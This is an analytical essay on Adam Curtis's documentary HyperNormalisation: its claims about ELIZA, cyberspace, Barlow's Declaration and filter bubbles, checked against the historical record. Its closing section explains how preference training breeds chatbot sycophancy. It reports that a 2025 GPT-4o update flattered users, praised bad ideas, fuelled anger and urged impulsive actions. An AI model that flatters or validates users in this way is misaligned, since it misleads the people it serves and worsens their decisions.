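# Adam Curtis's "HyperNormalisation" on ELIZA, cyberspace and filter bubbles

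## The film and its argument about computers

*HyperNormalisation* is a 166-minute documentary that the British filmmaker Adam Curtis made for the BBC, which released it on its streaming service, iPlayer, on 16 October 2016. It covers about forty years of politics, from New York City's debt crisis of 1975 to Brexit and Donald Trump's first campaign for president, with long stretches on Syria, Libya and the Soviet Union. In the part about computers, Curtis argues that they came to comfort people by reflecting them back to themselves, first in a 1960s chatbot and later on social media. Meanwhile, he says, the dream of a free cyberspace hid the growth of corporate power.

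Curtis has worked for the BBC since the early 1980s. Deamer (2018), in *Archive Rushes*, writes that Curtis's mosaic style emerged in the 1992 series *Pandora's Box*, in which his narration connects footage from the BBC's archive, some of it never broadcast. *HyperNormalisation* takes this style further. Its nine chapters jump between countries and decades, and mix news film with YouTube clips, disaster movies and a Jane Fonda workout video. Curtis told Adams (2016), in *Adam Curtis continues search for the hidden forces behind a century of chaos*, that he thought of the film as a novel with lots of characters, and that viewers have to trust that its parts will come together at the end.

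The title comes from Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist born in Leningrad who later taught at Berkeley. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), he used "hypernormalisation" to describe late Soviet life, in which people knew the system was failing but treated the pretence as normal because they could imagine no alternative. His account is partly about language, and Deamer explains that official Soviet speech lost its ambiguity and came to refer mostly to itself, until keeping up the form became "an end in itself". Curtis applies the word to the West.

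In his opening narration, which Deamer transcribes, Curtis accuses politicians, financiers and "technological utopians" of retreating and building "a simpler version of the world" to keep their hold on power. Everyone else, he says, went along with it "because the simplicity was reassuring". Curtis is describing a lie told from above that also benefits the people living inside it, and that benefit matters for what the film later claims about computers.

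### The argument in five steps

The material on computers lies scattered through the film, between Colonel Gaddafi, UFOs and suicide bombing. In logical order it goes like this:

1. **People disillusioned with politics retreated into cyberspace.** The word is the novelist William Gibson's, for a shared world inside computer networks. Veterans of the 1960s counterculture, above all John Perry Barlow, recast it as a free country beyond the reach of governments, at a time when banks and corporations were already building power in the same networks.

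2. **ELIZA showed that being reflected back makes people feel secure.** ELIZA was the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions and prompts. Harrison (2016), in *HyperNormalisation*, a review that shares the film's title, quotes the lesson Curtis draws in the narration: "what made people feel secure was having themselves reflected back to them."

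3. **Intelligent agents did the same for millions of people, by prediction.** In the film an intelligent agent is software that records what a person has done in order to predict what they will want. Much of what Curtis has in mind now goes by the name of recommender system: software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond.

4. **Feeds then closed people into bubbles run by a few corporations.** The writer Eli Pariser's term "filter bubble" means the narrowed view of the world that results when software selects what suits each user. Curtis put the point more bluntly in an interview just before the release, The Register's *Hypernormalisation*: "Mr Zuckerberg can now work out how to give you people like you." People who live this way, he added, grow "weaker and more fragile" and are lost when they come out.

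5. **Protest inside the bubbles changes nothing.** Occupy Wall Street and the Egyptian uprising of 2011 tried to work without leaders, as the internet was supposed to, and Curtis thinks both came to little. Americans who attacked Trump online in 2016 mostly supplied the social media companies with clicks. The internet is "brilliant for organising things", he told The Register, but once it has brought a crowd to Tahrir Square "it doesn't tell you what to do".

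These steps need different kinds of support. Curtis infers from the users of one program that people in general have a certain need, and even if those users did feel comforted, having their words reflected back may not have been the reason. The move from ELIZA to intelligent agents is an analogy. ELIZA repeated back what someone had just typed, while an agent uses a stored history to predict what comes next, so the two are alike in the feeling they are supposed to produce but hardly at all in how they work. Researchers can measure whether feeds put people in filter bubbles. The claim about protest could be true even if people in those bubbles still see outside views, because a movement can lack a programme for many other reasons.

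### Why ELIZA comes after Aladdin and Prozac

The film takes an odd route to ELIZA. It starts with Ulrich Beck, a German social theorist who, in Curtis's telling, decided after the Soviet collapse that the world had become too complex to change and that politicians should merely foresee dangers and avoid them. Curtis then turns to Aladdin, a computer system belonging to the investment company BlackRock. Aladdin compares current events with past records to spot investment risks and, according to the film, monitors about 7% of the world's financial assets. He then moves to the antidepressant Prozac, to ELIZA, and finally to intelligent agents.

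Aladdin, Prozac and ELIZA are connected by stability. Aladdin is meant to protect portfolios from shocks, Prozac evens out moods, and ELIZA reassures its users. As Curtis presents it, each makes the world's problems easier to live with but leaves them unsolved. The film therefore treats ELIZA less as an episode in the history of AI than as an early tool of management, and links the chatbot to politics because a reassured public has less reason to demand anything.

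Curtis made the argument in general terms to The Register, describing the internet as "an engineering system based on feedback" and saying that engineers want stability. The standard example of stabilising feedback is a thermostat. It measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to cancel any drift. But feedback can also amplify, as when a microphone held too near its own loudspeaker picks up the sound and sends it round again louder, producing a howl. Curtis's argument relies on the stabilising kind of feedback, and it is not obvious that a social media feed works that way.

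Curtis follows the intelligent agents with a story about Trump's casino in Atlantic City. A gambler named Akio Kashiwagi had won millions there, so Trump brought in a card counter to study his habits and work out how to get the money back. The plan worked, and Kashiwagi lost 10 million dollars, but somebody murdered him before he had paid, and the casino went bankrupt. Harrison calls the episode a non-sequitur and thinks Curtis put it there to keep Trump in view until the ending. Its position right after the account of machines that predict people from their past behaviour suggests a simpler reason, which is to show that a prediction can be correct and still be useless, since Trump never got the money.

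### Curtis on AI, before and after the film

Curtis was suspicious of computers as a substitute for politics before he made *HyperNormalisation*. In a 2011 interview with The Register, he described a vision in which everyone would be a node in a network and society would run itself, without hierarchy, "helped by computers". He said he distrusted it "because I hadn't noticed power had disappeared". He traced the vision to information theory and to cybernetics, the post-war study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He had no objection to these ideas as engineering. His 2014 BBC blog post "Now Then" presented an earlier version of the film's argument.

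Curtis was dismissive of AI in 2016. "A lot of AI is an imaginative projection onto machines," he told The Register. "We fetishise machines at the moment." He said that Weizenbaum had thought AI ridiculous and had written ELIZA as a parody. This was six years before ChatGPT, and the AI in the news that year included Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist insults soon after its launch because people online had set out to provoke it. Curtis found this "terribly funny" and nearly put Tay in the film. Tay would have fit the film's argument awkwardly, because it also gave people back what they had put in but didn't soothe them.

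Curtis's later remarks are scattered and not entirely consistent. Brooks interviewed him in 2021, in *What Does The Future Hold?*, about a new series that partly covers the early AI laboratories. Curtis called the idea that data can reveal more about reality than humans know "one of the great mythologies of our time". He said people who believe it take the existing system as given and never ask who designed it or in whose interest. He also wondered whether modern technology might soon look like "a sort of con", and mentioned doubts in the advertising business about whether Google can target people as precisely as it claims. The argument of *HyperNormalisation* depends on such targeting working, because if software is poor at predicting what people want, intelligent agents cannot have enclosed anyone very tightly.

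*Time and Propinquity* (2022), a blog post, quotes Curtis on Jim Garrison, the New Orleans prosecutor who pursued a conspiracy behind the Kennedy assassination by looking for patterns among coincidences. "Funnily enough, that's exactly how artificial intelligence works," Curtis said. The comparison fits his 2021 complaint that a machine can find a pattern in data without determining whether it means anything.

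By 2025 Curtis also had a practical complaint about computers. In *Adam Curtis*, a profile in The Spectator, he told Jeffery that they "govern our lives, but nothing happens", meaning that there is nothing to film and that he could not face another shot of a server farm. ELIZA may appeal to him partly because the archive holds footage of a woman using it. He told Ewens (2025), in *Documentarian Adam Curtis*, that much of what people blame on the internet was already happening before it arrived. That is in tension with the film, which gives feeds a large role in isolating people from one another. Osman and Hyde (2025) also discussed AI with him that June in a podcast interview, *Adam Curtis on AI, the BBC and Bucks Fizz*. A search found no comments by him on AI from 2026.

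### Objections to the method, and the replies

Harrison applies the ELIZA lesson to Curtis himself and suggests that the film may make its viewers feel secure by reflecting them back to themselves. He points out that the film, which is partly about echo chambers, is on iPlayer, where mostly people who already like Curtis will find it, whereas Curtis's broadcast series could reach a hostile viewer by accident.

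This worry has some merit. Curtis told Adams that he chose iPlayer for the freedom to ignore hour-long slots, which explains the decision but doesn't address the concern about his audience. Ewens describes that audience as disappointed millennials and the kind of people who took part in Occupy. But the publicity for Osman and Hyde's podcast lists Elon Musk and Kanye West among Curtis's followers, so if his work is a mirror, it flatters a fairly mixed group. Curtis seems to take the worry seriously, since he ends his 2025 series *Shifty* by asking whether the series is itself feeding the technology industry's system of control.

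Jenkins (2016) objects in *The dirty tricks and shady tactics of Adam Curtis* that Curtis generalises just as his targets do, talking about "the people", "everyone" and "politicians" and hardly ever saying "maybe". Adams answers that the films are openly subjective essays that never pretend to be definitive history, and that Curtis often begins with "This is a story about". This is a fair defence of the mood and the jump cuts, but a weaker one of the sentence about ELIZA, which states as a finding what makes people feel secure and should therefore be accurate even in an essay.

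A more political attack came from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *HyperDramatisation* calls it audacious to give suicide bombers, AI, austerity, Prozac and the newsfeed a single origin, and concludes that Curtis has produced "a simplified, conspiratorial fiction himself". It argues that governments have always lied, and that the only new thing may be that more people notice. It also disputes his picture of free-market thinking as a faith in stable systems and predictive models, arguing that the best case for markets is that nobody can predict the future, which is why planning fails and prices are needed. The casino story suggests Curtis would agree that the future is unpredictable, but he and the Institute differ over who believes in prediction. The Institute also argues that the internet has brought enormous benefits to millions of people, and that even if it brings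 cleverer marketing, some narcissism and some echo chambers, "it's still a good deal".

Curtis told Brooks that he had never put forward a conspiracy theory in any of his films, and that the label has become shorthand for anyone who challenges the mainstream account. He has a good case when it comes to the argument about computers, because nobody in it plots to pacify the public. Weizenbaum writes a program, companies learn what people respond to, and users enjoy the result. But this doesn't answer the Institute, which accepts that echo chambers exist and says they are worth putting up with for the benefits. To answer that, Curtis would have to show how much damage echo chambers do, which the film doesn't measure.

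Deamer offers the fullest defence of the film's form. He quotes one critic's complaint of "questionable leaps of logic" and responds by drawing on Friedrich Nietzsche's essay "On Truth and Lie in an Extra-Moral Sense" (1873). Nietzsche argues there that every truth is a human construction and that most people forget this. For Deamer, an account that shows its gaps and contradictions is therefore more honest than one that hides them behind a clean storyline. He argues that the abrupt shifts of *HyperNormalisation* keep complexity in view, whereas a conventional documentary would tell another simple story while criticising the harm such stories do. He recognises that this reasoning risks justifying anything, and adds that "not all illusions are truths".

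Deamer's defence works best for the long, wandering sequences on terror and the Middle East. But in the argument about computers, Curtis confidently draws a fairly straight line of cause and effect from ELIZA to intelligent agents to the feed, with few of the ambiguities that Deamer admires.

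## Cyberspace as corporate territory and as free country

About thirty-six minutes into the film, Curtis begins an eleven-minute segment contrasting William Gibson's and John Perry Barlow's ideas of cyberspace. In Gibson's version, corporations hold the power and no law protects the hackers who break in, while Barlow's is a free country. Curtis thinks Gibson saw what was happening and Barlow helped to hide it. *Tech-Hippies & Cyber-Punks Have Beef* (2019), a blog post on the segment, quotes Curtis summing it up by asking whether Barlow's rhetoric was "a convenient camouflage hiding the emergence of a new and growing power".

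### Gibson's corporate network

The word "cyberspace" first appeared in "Burning Chrome", Gibson's 1982 short story about two hackers who rob a brothel owner with underworld connections. It is set in the Sprawl, which EBSCO's *Burning Chrome by William Gibson* describes as a dystopia dominated by megacorporations. Gibson developed the idea of cyberspace in his first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), where hackers wear electrodes that let them see the world's data as glowing shapes in a dark space. In a passage reproduced on Zhurnaly, a personal website, the hero, Case, sees the scarlet pyramid of a nuclear power authority, the green cubes of the Mitsubishi Bank of America, and far above them the military's systems, "forever beyond his reach".

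Trespassing in this space is dangerous. *William Gibson* (Brians, 2016), a university study guide to the novel, explains that another hacker, Dixie Flatline, got his nickname by going through brain death three times. Case himself stole from criminals, and a nerve-damaging toxin then shut him out of cyberspace.

Curtis has the novel broadly right, and Gibson confirmed the main point in a 1997 interview for the BBC series *The Net*. According to Big Think's *Watch William Gibson discuss the unintended consequences of new technologies*, he said that the cyberspace of *Neuromancer* is "all corporate", apart from the "cybernetic car thieves" who skulk through it stealing scraps of information. But cyberspace is somewhat less lawless in the novel than in the film. Gibson's own definition, which opens *Cyberpunk and Cyberculture*, a study of the genre, mentions "billions of legitimate operators"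 and children learning mathematics. The novel also has a police force that stops computers from becoming too intelligent.

Gibson gives Curtis less support on the real internet. He told the BBC that there was "effectively no internet to extrapolate from" when he wrote the book, and that the real one had developed in the opposite direction. It had no top-down hierarchy like that of broadcast television, and a talented fifteen-year-old could make a better website than an entertainment conglomerate. He said in the same interview that what the internet had become surprised him as much as the collapse of the Soviet Union (Open Culture, *Pioneering Sci-Fi Author William Gibson Predicts...*, 2019). Although his fictional version was dark, Gibson's view of the actual network in the mid-1990s was fairly close to Barlow's.

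In the interview *I don't even have a modem* (Josefsson, 1994), Gibson said that he loved the internet because nobody owned it, but he worried that large companies wanted to replace it with an "infomall", where people would pay for each item from a menu that a corporation had assembled. He also called cyberspace the place where "the bank keeps your money", which is close to Curtis's point about finance moving into the networks. These remarks support the film's argument better than *Neuromancer* does. Gibson later told Michigan Public (2020) that the novel's cyberspace was "nothing at all like" the internet people live with, which he found mostly banal and silly.

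### From the Acid Tests to the WELL

Curtis discusses LSD between his segments on Gibson and Barlow. Barlow wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, who played at the Acid Tests, the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey held in California in the mid-1960s. In the film, cyberspace replaces LSD as an escape from a corrupt political world. Curtis presents the "cyberthons", gatherings meant to bring the cyberspace movement together, as the new Acid Tests. He adds that they soon became commercial, which made some of the people involved uncomfortable.

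Barlow's online home, a computer bulletin board called the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), did have ties to the 1960s counterculture. Stewart Brand, one of its founders, had helped to stage the Trips Festival, a large public version of the Acid Tests, in 1966. In *Desperados of the DataSphere*, the opening part of his 1990 essay "Crime and Puzzlement", Barlow describes many of the people talking on the WELL as "aging techno-hippies" and writes that anyone entering this world "forsakes both body and place".

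Gibson's character Case also wants to get away from his body, which he despises as "meat". He thinks of cyberspace as "his distanceless home, his country", so the idea of cyberspace as a country appeared in Gibson's dystopia before Barlow's utopia. Gibson told Josefsson that he had always presented this attitude as "almost pathological", but Barlow took it up as a hope.

But LSD was only one influence on Barlow. *Is Computer Hacking a Crime?* (Harper's Magazine, 1990) introduced him as a lyricist, retired cattle rancher and former Republican county chairman. His favourite comparison for cyberspace was the nineteenth-century American West, and a Wyoming rancher's dislike of Washington probably shaped his politics at least as much as Kesey's parties did. The film mostly leaves out this side of him.

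### What Barlow declared

*A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) was a response to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which President Clinton had just signed. In his covering email, Barlow complained that the act would fine people $250,000 for swearing online. He wrote the text in Davos, Switzerland, where, according to Boing Boing (2016), he had been addressing world leaders on the internet and human rights.

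Barlow tells the "Governments of the Industrial World" to stay out, and later names seven of them, from China to the United States. Like Jefferson in 1776, he begins by arguing that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed, and he says the people of cyberspace never gave theirs. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since those people were also citizens of ordinary countries, and Barlow concedes that they still consent to government rule "over our bodies".

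John Perry Barlow thinks laws about property, expression and identity cannot apply in cyberspace because it lies outside every country's borders and contains no matter. He adds that governments have no methods of enforcement that its inhabitants have "true reason to fear". But every user and every computer is in a physical place that government agents can reach.

Barlow also denies that governments made cyberspace. He calls it "an act of nature" that grows through its users' collective actions. This is historically wrong, because the internet grew out of Arpanet, a network the US Defense Department funded.

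He offers unwritten codes and the Golden Rule in place of law, and promises a world that everyone may enter regardless of race, wealth or birth. Gibson had already seen a problem with that promise. He told Josefsson about television footage of the Los Angeles riots, in which looters emptied an electronics shop but left the Macintosh dealership next door untouched. He thought this showed that computers belonged to "the middle classes and up" and that the poor had no interest in them.

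Barlow says very little about corporations. He attacks the "information industries" for seeking laws that would "claim to own speech itself", by which he means copyright, but he never mentions banks, credit agencies or the companies that own the telephone lines. He even counts "the wealth of our marketplaces" among the things that cyberspace created without government help. Anyone who took their politics from the *Declaration* would have learned to watch the state and not the company holding their records, so Curtis's argument is well supported on this point.

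Still, the threat from the state was real. In 1997 the US Supreme Court, part of one of the governments Barlow had told to leave cyberspace alone, struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act.

### The credit record

Curtis uses two young hackers, Phiber Optik and Acid Phreak, to challenge the *Declaration*. As he tells it, they thought Barlow's vision ignored the real powers online. They disputed Barlow's claim that cyberspace had no hierarchies, and proved their point by taking his credit record from TRW, a defence contractor that also kept credit files on millions of Americans.

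The theft did happen, but it came out of an argument about whether an unprotected computer deserves a break-in. Harper's Magazine had invited about forty people to a discussion of hacking, held on the WELL. Barlow said he never locked his house. Acid Phreak asked where he lived, and Barlow gave his address in Pinedale, Wyoming, and called Acid Phreak a punk. Two days later, Barlow wrote that if you swapped these hackers' modems for skateboards, little would change. Phiber Optik objected to the comparison and posted Barlow's credit history. Harper's left the record out of its printed version, in which Optik said he was not showing off and simply found Barlow's "high-and-mighty attitude" annoying. Acid Phreak did then make a political point, asking why TRW kept files on people's colour and religion.

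Barlow was frightened and imagined the hackers ruining his credit rating. He wrote that to a middle-class American, a credit rating "has become nearly identical to his freedom". He later learned that looking up a TRW credit file was fairly easy, but altering one was not.

The dates are a bigger problem for the film:

- **December 1989:** Harper's holds its discussion on the WELL, and Optik posts the record.
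- **24 January 1990:** the Secret Service raids the homes of Acid Phreak and Phiber Optik. Mondo 2000's *Do G-Men Dream Of Electric Sheep?* (2018) gives the same dates for the discussion and the raids.
- **8 June 1990:** Barlow finishes "Crime and Puzzlement".
- **10 July 1990:** Barlow and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor launch the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online.
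- **8 February 1996:** Barlow writes the *Declaration*.

The hackers' attack came more than six years before the *Declaration*, but Curtis puts the *Declaration* first, which makes the attack look like a rebuttal.

Barlow already knew about TRW before Optik posted the credit record. More than a week earlier, on the second day of the discussion, he complained that TRW and the FBI "owned" scraps of his life. The next day he called the existence of proprietary data about him "theft". He went on to describe institutions as "functionally remorseless" and said they needed checking.

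The true order of events doesn't fit Curtis's story of a dreamer woken by two teenagers. But it makes the omission in the *Declaration* harder to excuse, because by 1996 Barlow had known about corporate files for years and had seen his own on a screen. "Camouflage" still suggests an intention to hide something, but more likely he had acquired a different enemy in the meantime.

### How the hackers led to the EFF

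After the posting, Barlow asked Optik to telephone him and found "an intelligent, civilized, and surprisingly principled kid of 18". He later had dinner with both hackers in Manhattan and described himself as becoming their scoutmaster. Then he heard about the raids, in which agents with drawn guns had burst in on Acid Phreak's twelve-year-old sister. They told his mother that her son had caused a nationwide failure of AT&T's telephone network, although the company had already taken responsibility for it.

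*A Man From the FBI* (Barlow, 1991) dates the start of the EFF to 1 May 1990, when an FBI agent visited Barlow to ask about stolen Apple software. The agent normally investigated livestock theft, and Barlow had to spend much of the visit explaining what the software was. The agent's confusion helped Barlow make sense of the raids on the hackers he had met through Harper's. He posted an account on the WELL, and Kapor, who had also had a visit from the FBI, flew to Wyoming to see him. Within weeks, Kapor was paying for lawyers to meet two of the hackers, Phiber Optik and Acid Phreak. Curtis casts these two as the refuters of Barlow's dream, but they were among the first to benefit from the organisation that grew out of it.

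One of the EFF's early cases complicates the idea in Curtis's question of a corporate power "way beyond politics". Federal prosecutors charged Craig Neidorf, a student who had taken part in the Harper's discussion, with transporting stolen property because his online magazine had published a document from the telephone company BellSouth. The indictment valued the document at $79,449. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after a defence witness was ready to testify that prosecutors had seriously overstated its value. Barlow blamed telephone company officials for misinforming the prosecutors. In this case corporate power worked through the police and the courts, and Barlow, who was watching the police, could see the company's part too. His own side also attracted computer money, since Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, and John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems,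 offered large donations.

Barlow seems never to have recanted. On the twentieth anniversary of the *Declaration*, two years before his death, Boing Boing wrote that he "has never let up on his vision". Quartz marked the same anniversary with an article titled *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*.

### Occupy Wall Street and Tahrir Square

Barlow had written that cyberspace had no elected government and was unlikely to have one, because order would come from its members' shared habits. Curtis sees protesters trying this idea on the street in 2011. Occupy Wall Street set up camp in a New York park that September and made decisions in open assemblies. Curtis complains that the networks filled the park and Tahrir Square in Cairo but gave neither crowd a picture of the society it wanted.

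The film again presents events out of order, covering Occupy before Egypt. Egyptians filled Tahrir Square in January 2011, almost eight months before the New York camp, and *Adbusters*, the magazine that called for Occupy, asked its readers whether they were ready for "a Tahrir moment". The Egyptians also had a definite first demand, that President Hosni Mubarak resign, and he did so after eighteen days. The government shut down most of the country's internet access early in the protests, but the crowds kept growing, so the internet can't have been the only thing bringing people out.

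The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who studied protests in Egypt, Turkey and the United States, offers a different explanation in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Older movements, such as the American civil rights movement, had to spend months or years on dull organising before they could bring out a large crowd, and this taught them to make decisions together. A networked movement can reach the same size in days without learning this, and when its first tactic stops working, it has no accepted way to choose another or to negotiate. On her account, a movement could therefore get stuck even if it had a good picture of the future. Tufekci also traces the distrust of leaders to protest cultures much older than social media.

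Events in Egypt don't show which of them is right. The Muslim Brotherhood, whose candidate won the 2012 presidential election, had both a religious idea of the society it wanted and decades of organisation. The army removed him a year later, so having both was not enough to hold power against armed force.

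## ELIZA and present-day chatbots

Curtis presents cyberspace as somewhere for disillusioned people to go. His claim that computers also comforted them relies on ELIZA, whose reputation for comforting people comes largely from one story about a secretary. The program was simple enough for anyone to follow, so readers can check what it gave back to its users and whether that was likely what they valued.

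### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA ran on a mainframe at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and people used it through a typewriter connected to the machine. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains that he kept the program separate from its script, a list of keywords with rules for turning a sentence into a reply. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum printed it in full, which makes it possible to trace what happened when a user typed "My mother takes care of me":

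1. **Find the keyword.** The program looked up each word in the script, from left to right, and kept the one with the highest rank. Here that was "my", which has a rank of 2.

2. **Swap the pronouns.** During the same scan it changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", giving "your mother takes care of you".

3. **Split the sentence.** The first pattern listed under "my" requires the word "your" and, somewhere after it, a word that the script labels as family. "Mother" has that label, so the pattern fitted, and the program cut off whatever followed it: "takes care of you".

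4. **Fill a template.** This pattern has four templates, which the program used in turn. It had already used "Tell me more about your family" for the user's previous remark. The next template was "Who else in your family", followed by the piece cut off in step 3, so the reply was "Who else in your family takes care of you".

The other two templates appear later in the same conversation, in order. "My father" produced "Your father", and "My father is afraid of everybody" produced "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The program was working through a list of four templates, though to a reader it looks like a therapist taking a growing interest in the family.

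Ranking made the replies more pointed. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". A rule for "I" would give a dull reply such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". He ranked "everybody" higher because people who generalize often have someone specific in mind, and the program could then ask who. The highest rank in the script, 50, belongs to "computer" and its variants, so any mention of computers was likely to prompt a question about whether they worried the user.

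If the program found no keyword, it usually printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", but sometimes it used a stored remark instead. When the user typed only "Bullies", it printed a question about whether this was connected with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The program used that remark because it was the oldest in its store, although the question looks insightful.

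In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the original program could do this. They worked from a printout found in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT in 2021, and on 21 December 2024 they got the program running on a simulated IBM 7094, the type of computer he had used. With the published script, it reproduced the famous conversation except in two places, where this version of the code lacked a feature described in Weizenbaum's paper. It also crashed if anyone typed a number.

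### Why a therapist

The DOCTOR script imitates a therapist who follows Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose method is mostly to repeat the patient's statements back and let the patient decide what to discuss next. Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because one side can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The program needed no facts about boats because the user supplied both those facts and a reason for the question.

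Weizenbaum added that this assumption helps speakers keep their "sense of being heard and understood". That is quite close to Curtis's lesson that people feel secure when something reflects them back to themselves. But Weizenbaum describes what users believe about the listener, and repeating their words is only one way to encourage that belief.

The published conversation contains less reflection than its reputation suggests. Only two of the program's fifteen replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here" and "Your father", simply repeat the user's words back to her. Eleven are questions, and three of those, such as "In what way", use nothing she had said. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might have enjoyed being asked about herself. The script is also not especially soothing. It contains almost no praise or agreement, and some of its lines are rather sharp, including "You are being a bit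 negative" and "I am not interested in names".

### The secretary

Weizenbaum told the story of his secretary several times. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of a group researching ELIZA's history, quote two printed versions. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" The version in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is much the same. In a recording broadcast by 99% Invisible, a podcast about design, Weizenbaum says he invited her to try it and was looking over her shoulder as she typed.

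The discrepancy is small, but there isn't much other evidence. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* adds that some people sat at the terminal for hours and that others refused to let Weizenbaum record their sessions. These are anecdotes too, with no count of the people who tried the program and found it boring.

Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations into the published one, rather than recording one person confiding in a machine. They found no proof that its "young lady" was the secretary, as writers often assume. They also found an earlier version, dated 22 March 1965, in which she hopes to get along with her father. The published paper changes this to her mother. The restored program shows that the machine's lines follow from its rules, but Weizenbaum tidied up the human ones.

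According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), a team at Massachusetts General Hospital studied people's exchanges with ELIZA to learn how two-person conversations work. Weizenbaum himself never ran the experiments he had sketched. To support Curtis's lesson, someone would have had to compare ELIZA with a program that responded just as readily but didn't repeat the user's words. The secretary's story is not a substitute for that comparison.

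### Other reasons to confide in a machine

The usual explanation is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies resemble those of someone who understands. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Shrager, who is kinder to the users, argues that they were interpreting the program's words as people interpret everything else, and that being misled now and then is a normal result.

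The secretary is an odd example of delusion, since Weizenbaum says she knew she was typing to a machine. A wish for privacy explains her request at least as well. Her employer was reading what she wrote, and she might have asked him to leave if she had been writing in a diary. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility, crediting it to the sociologist Michael Lynch, and notes that this explanation is less reassuring now that many chatbots store detailed logs.

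People may also confide in a machine because it won't think less of them. Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), in which an animated interviewer asked people personal questions. Those who believed a computer was running the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person was, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. This is better evidence than the secretary's story, and it suggests that people confide more readily when they think no person is listening.

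The sociologist Harold Garfinkel offered an explanation that undermines Curtis's more. In the late 1950s he invited people to try what he presented as a new approach to psychotherapy. Speaking through a microphone, each participant asked a "counsellor" yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem and commented on each answer before asking the next. The answers were random, but participants made sense of them and explained what the counsellor must have had in mind. Eisenmann and colleagues report that the effort of working this out typically left people more satisfied with the conversation.

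If people can take satisfaction in a random "yes", which reflects nothing back, then reflection isn't necessary, and ELIZA's users may have been responding to meaning they had put there themselves. Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968 and thought it supplied only half of each exchange. The comparison is imperfect because his earlier participants believed they were talking to a human counsellor.

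### What Weizenbaum made of it

Curtis's description of ELIZA as a parody by a man who thought AI ridiculous is partly right. In a 1962 article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", which Shrager quotes at length, Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes such a program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He suggested measuring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. He also used the word "parody" in his 1976 book, but he said the script parodied a therapist.

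But Weizenbaum also proposed serious research in the 1966 paper. He wanted to tell some subjects that a person was typing the replies, make the program gradually worse, and see when they stopped believing it. Shrager concludes that ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that DOCTOR was only a demonstration. His evidence includes an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, on how people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment. Berry, Ciston and colleagues also treat ELIZA as a platform in their 2026 book *Inventing ELIZA*. Lane and colleagues are less certain of its purpose and allow that it may have been "a bit of an anti-AI".

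Weizenbaum's plans for a better ELIZA fit Curtis's account badly. The existing program hid its failures to understand, and he wanted a successor that would reveal them. It would build a picture of the user's beliefs and use it to detect contradictions and rationalisations. He predicted that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments".

Weizenbaum was alarmed by how much authority people might give to a machine. In his 1966 paper, he warned that an illusion of understanding could lead people to trust a computer's judgement as well, adding, "A certain danger lurks there." Some psychiatrists soon urged him to develop ELIZA for treating patients. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had worked with him, wanted to use such programs for therapy, which Weizenbaum considered dehumanising. By 1976 Weizenbaum had concluded that computers should never do certain jobs, however capable they became,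 because those jobs called for human judgement and sympathy. He called the idea of a computer judge or therapist "a monstrous obscenity".

This is a different moral from Curtis's, but another part of the 1976 book would have suited the film well. Weizenbaum argues there that computers arrived just in time to help large American institutions cope with their growing workloads without reform, and so preserved a political order that might otherwise have had to change. This argument, which doesn't depend on the secretary's reaction to ELIZA, is close to Curtis's idea of the computer as a tool for keeping things stable.

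### Training a chatbot to please

Present-day chatbots compose their replies using language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, instead of a list of templates. Current models can follow a long conversation. If a user describes a boat ride, a model can discuss the tides, question the route or point out that the boat was overloaded. Shrager wrote in 2024 that language models were "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation took a new direction, but that comparison is out of date.

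ELIZA hardly ever agreed with the user. When told "You are very helpful", it asked what made the user think so. A present-day chatbot can add something new, so it can also say that the user is right and give reasons.

Part of the training can encourage this. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with that model. If people choose the more agreeable reply slightly more often than it deserves, the scoring model learns that preference and the chatbot learns to satisfy it, even if nobody asked for flattery. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes the reply less accurate or the advice worse.

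On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of it praising terrible ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

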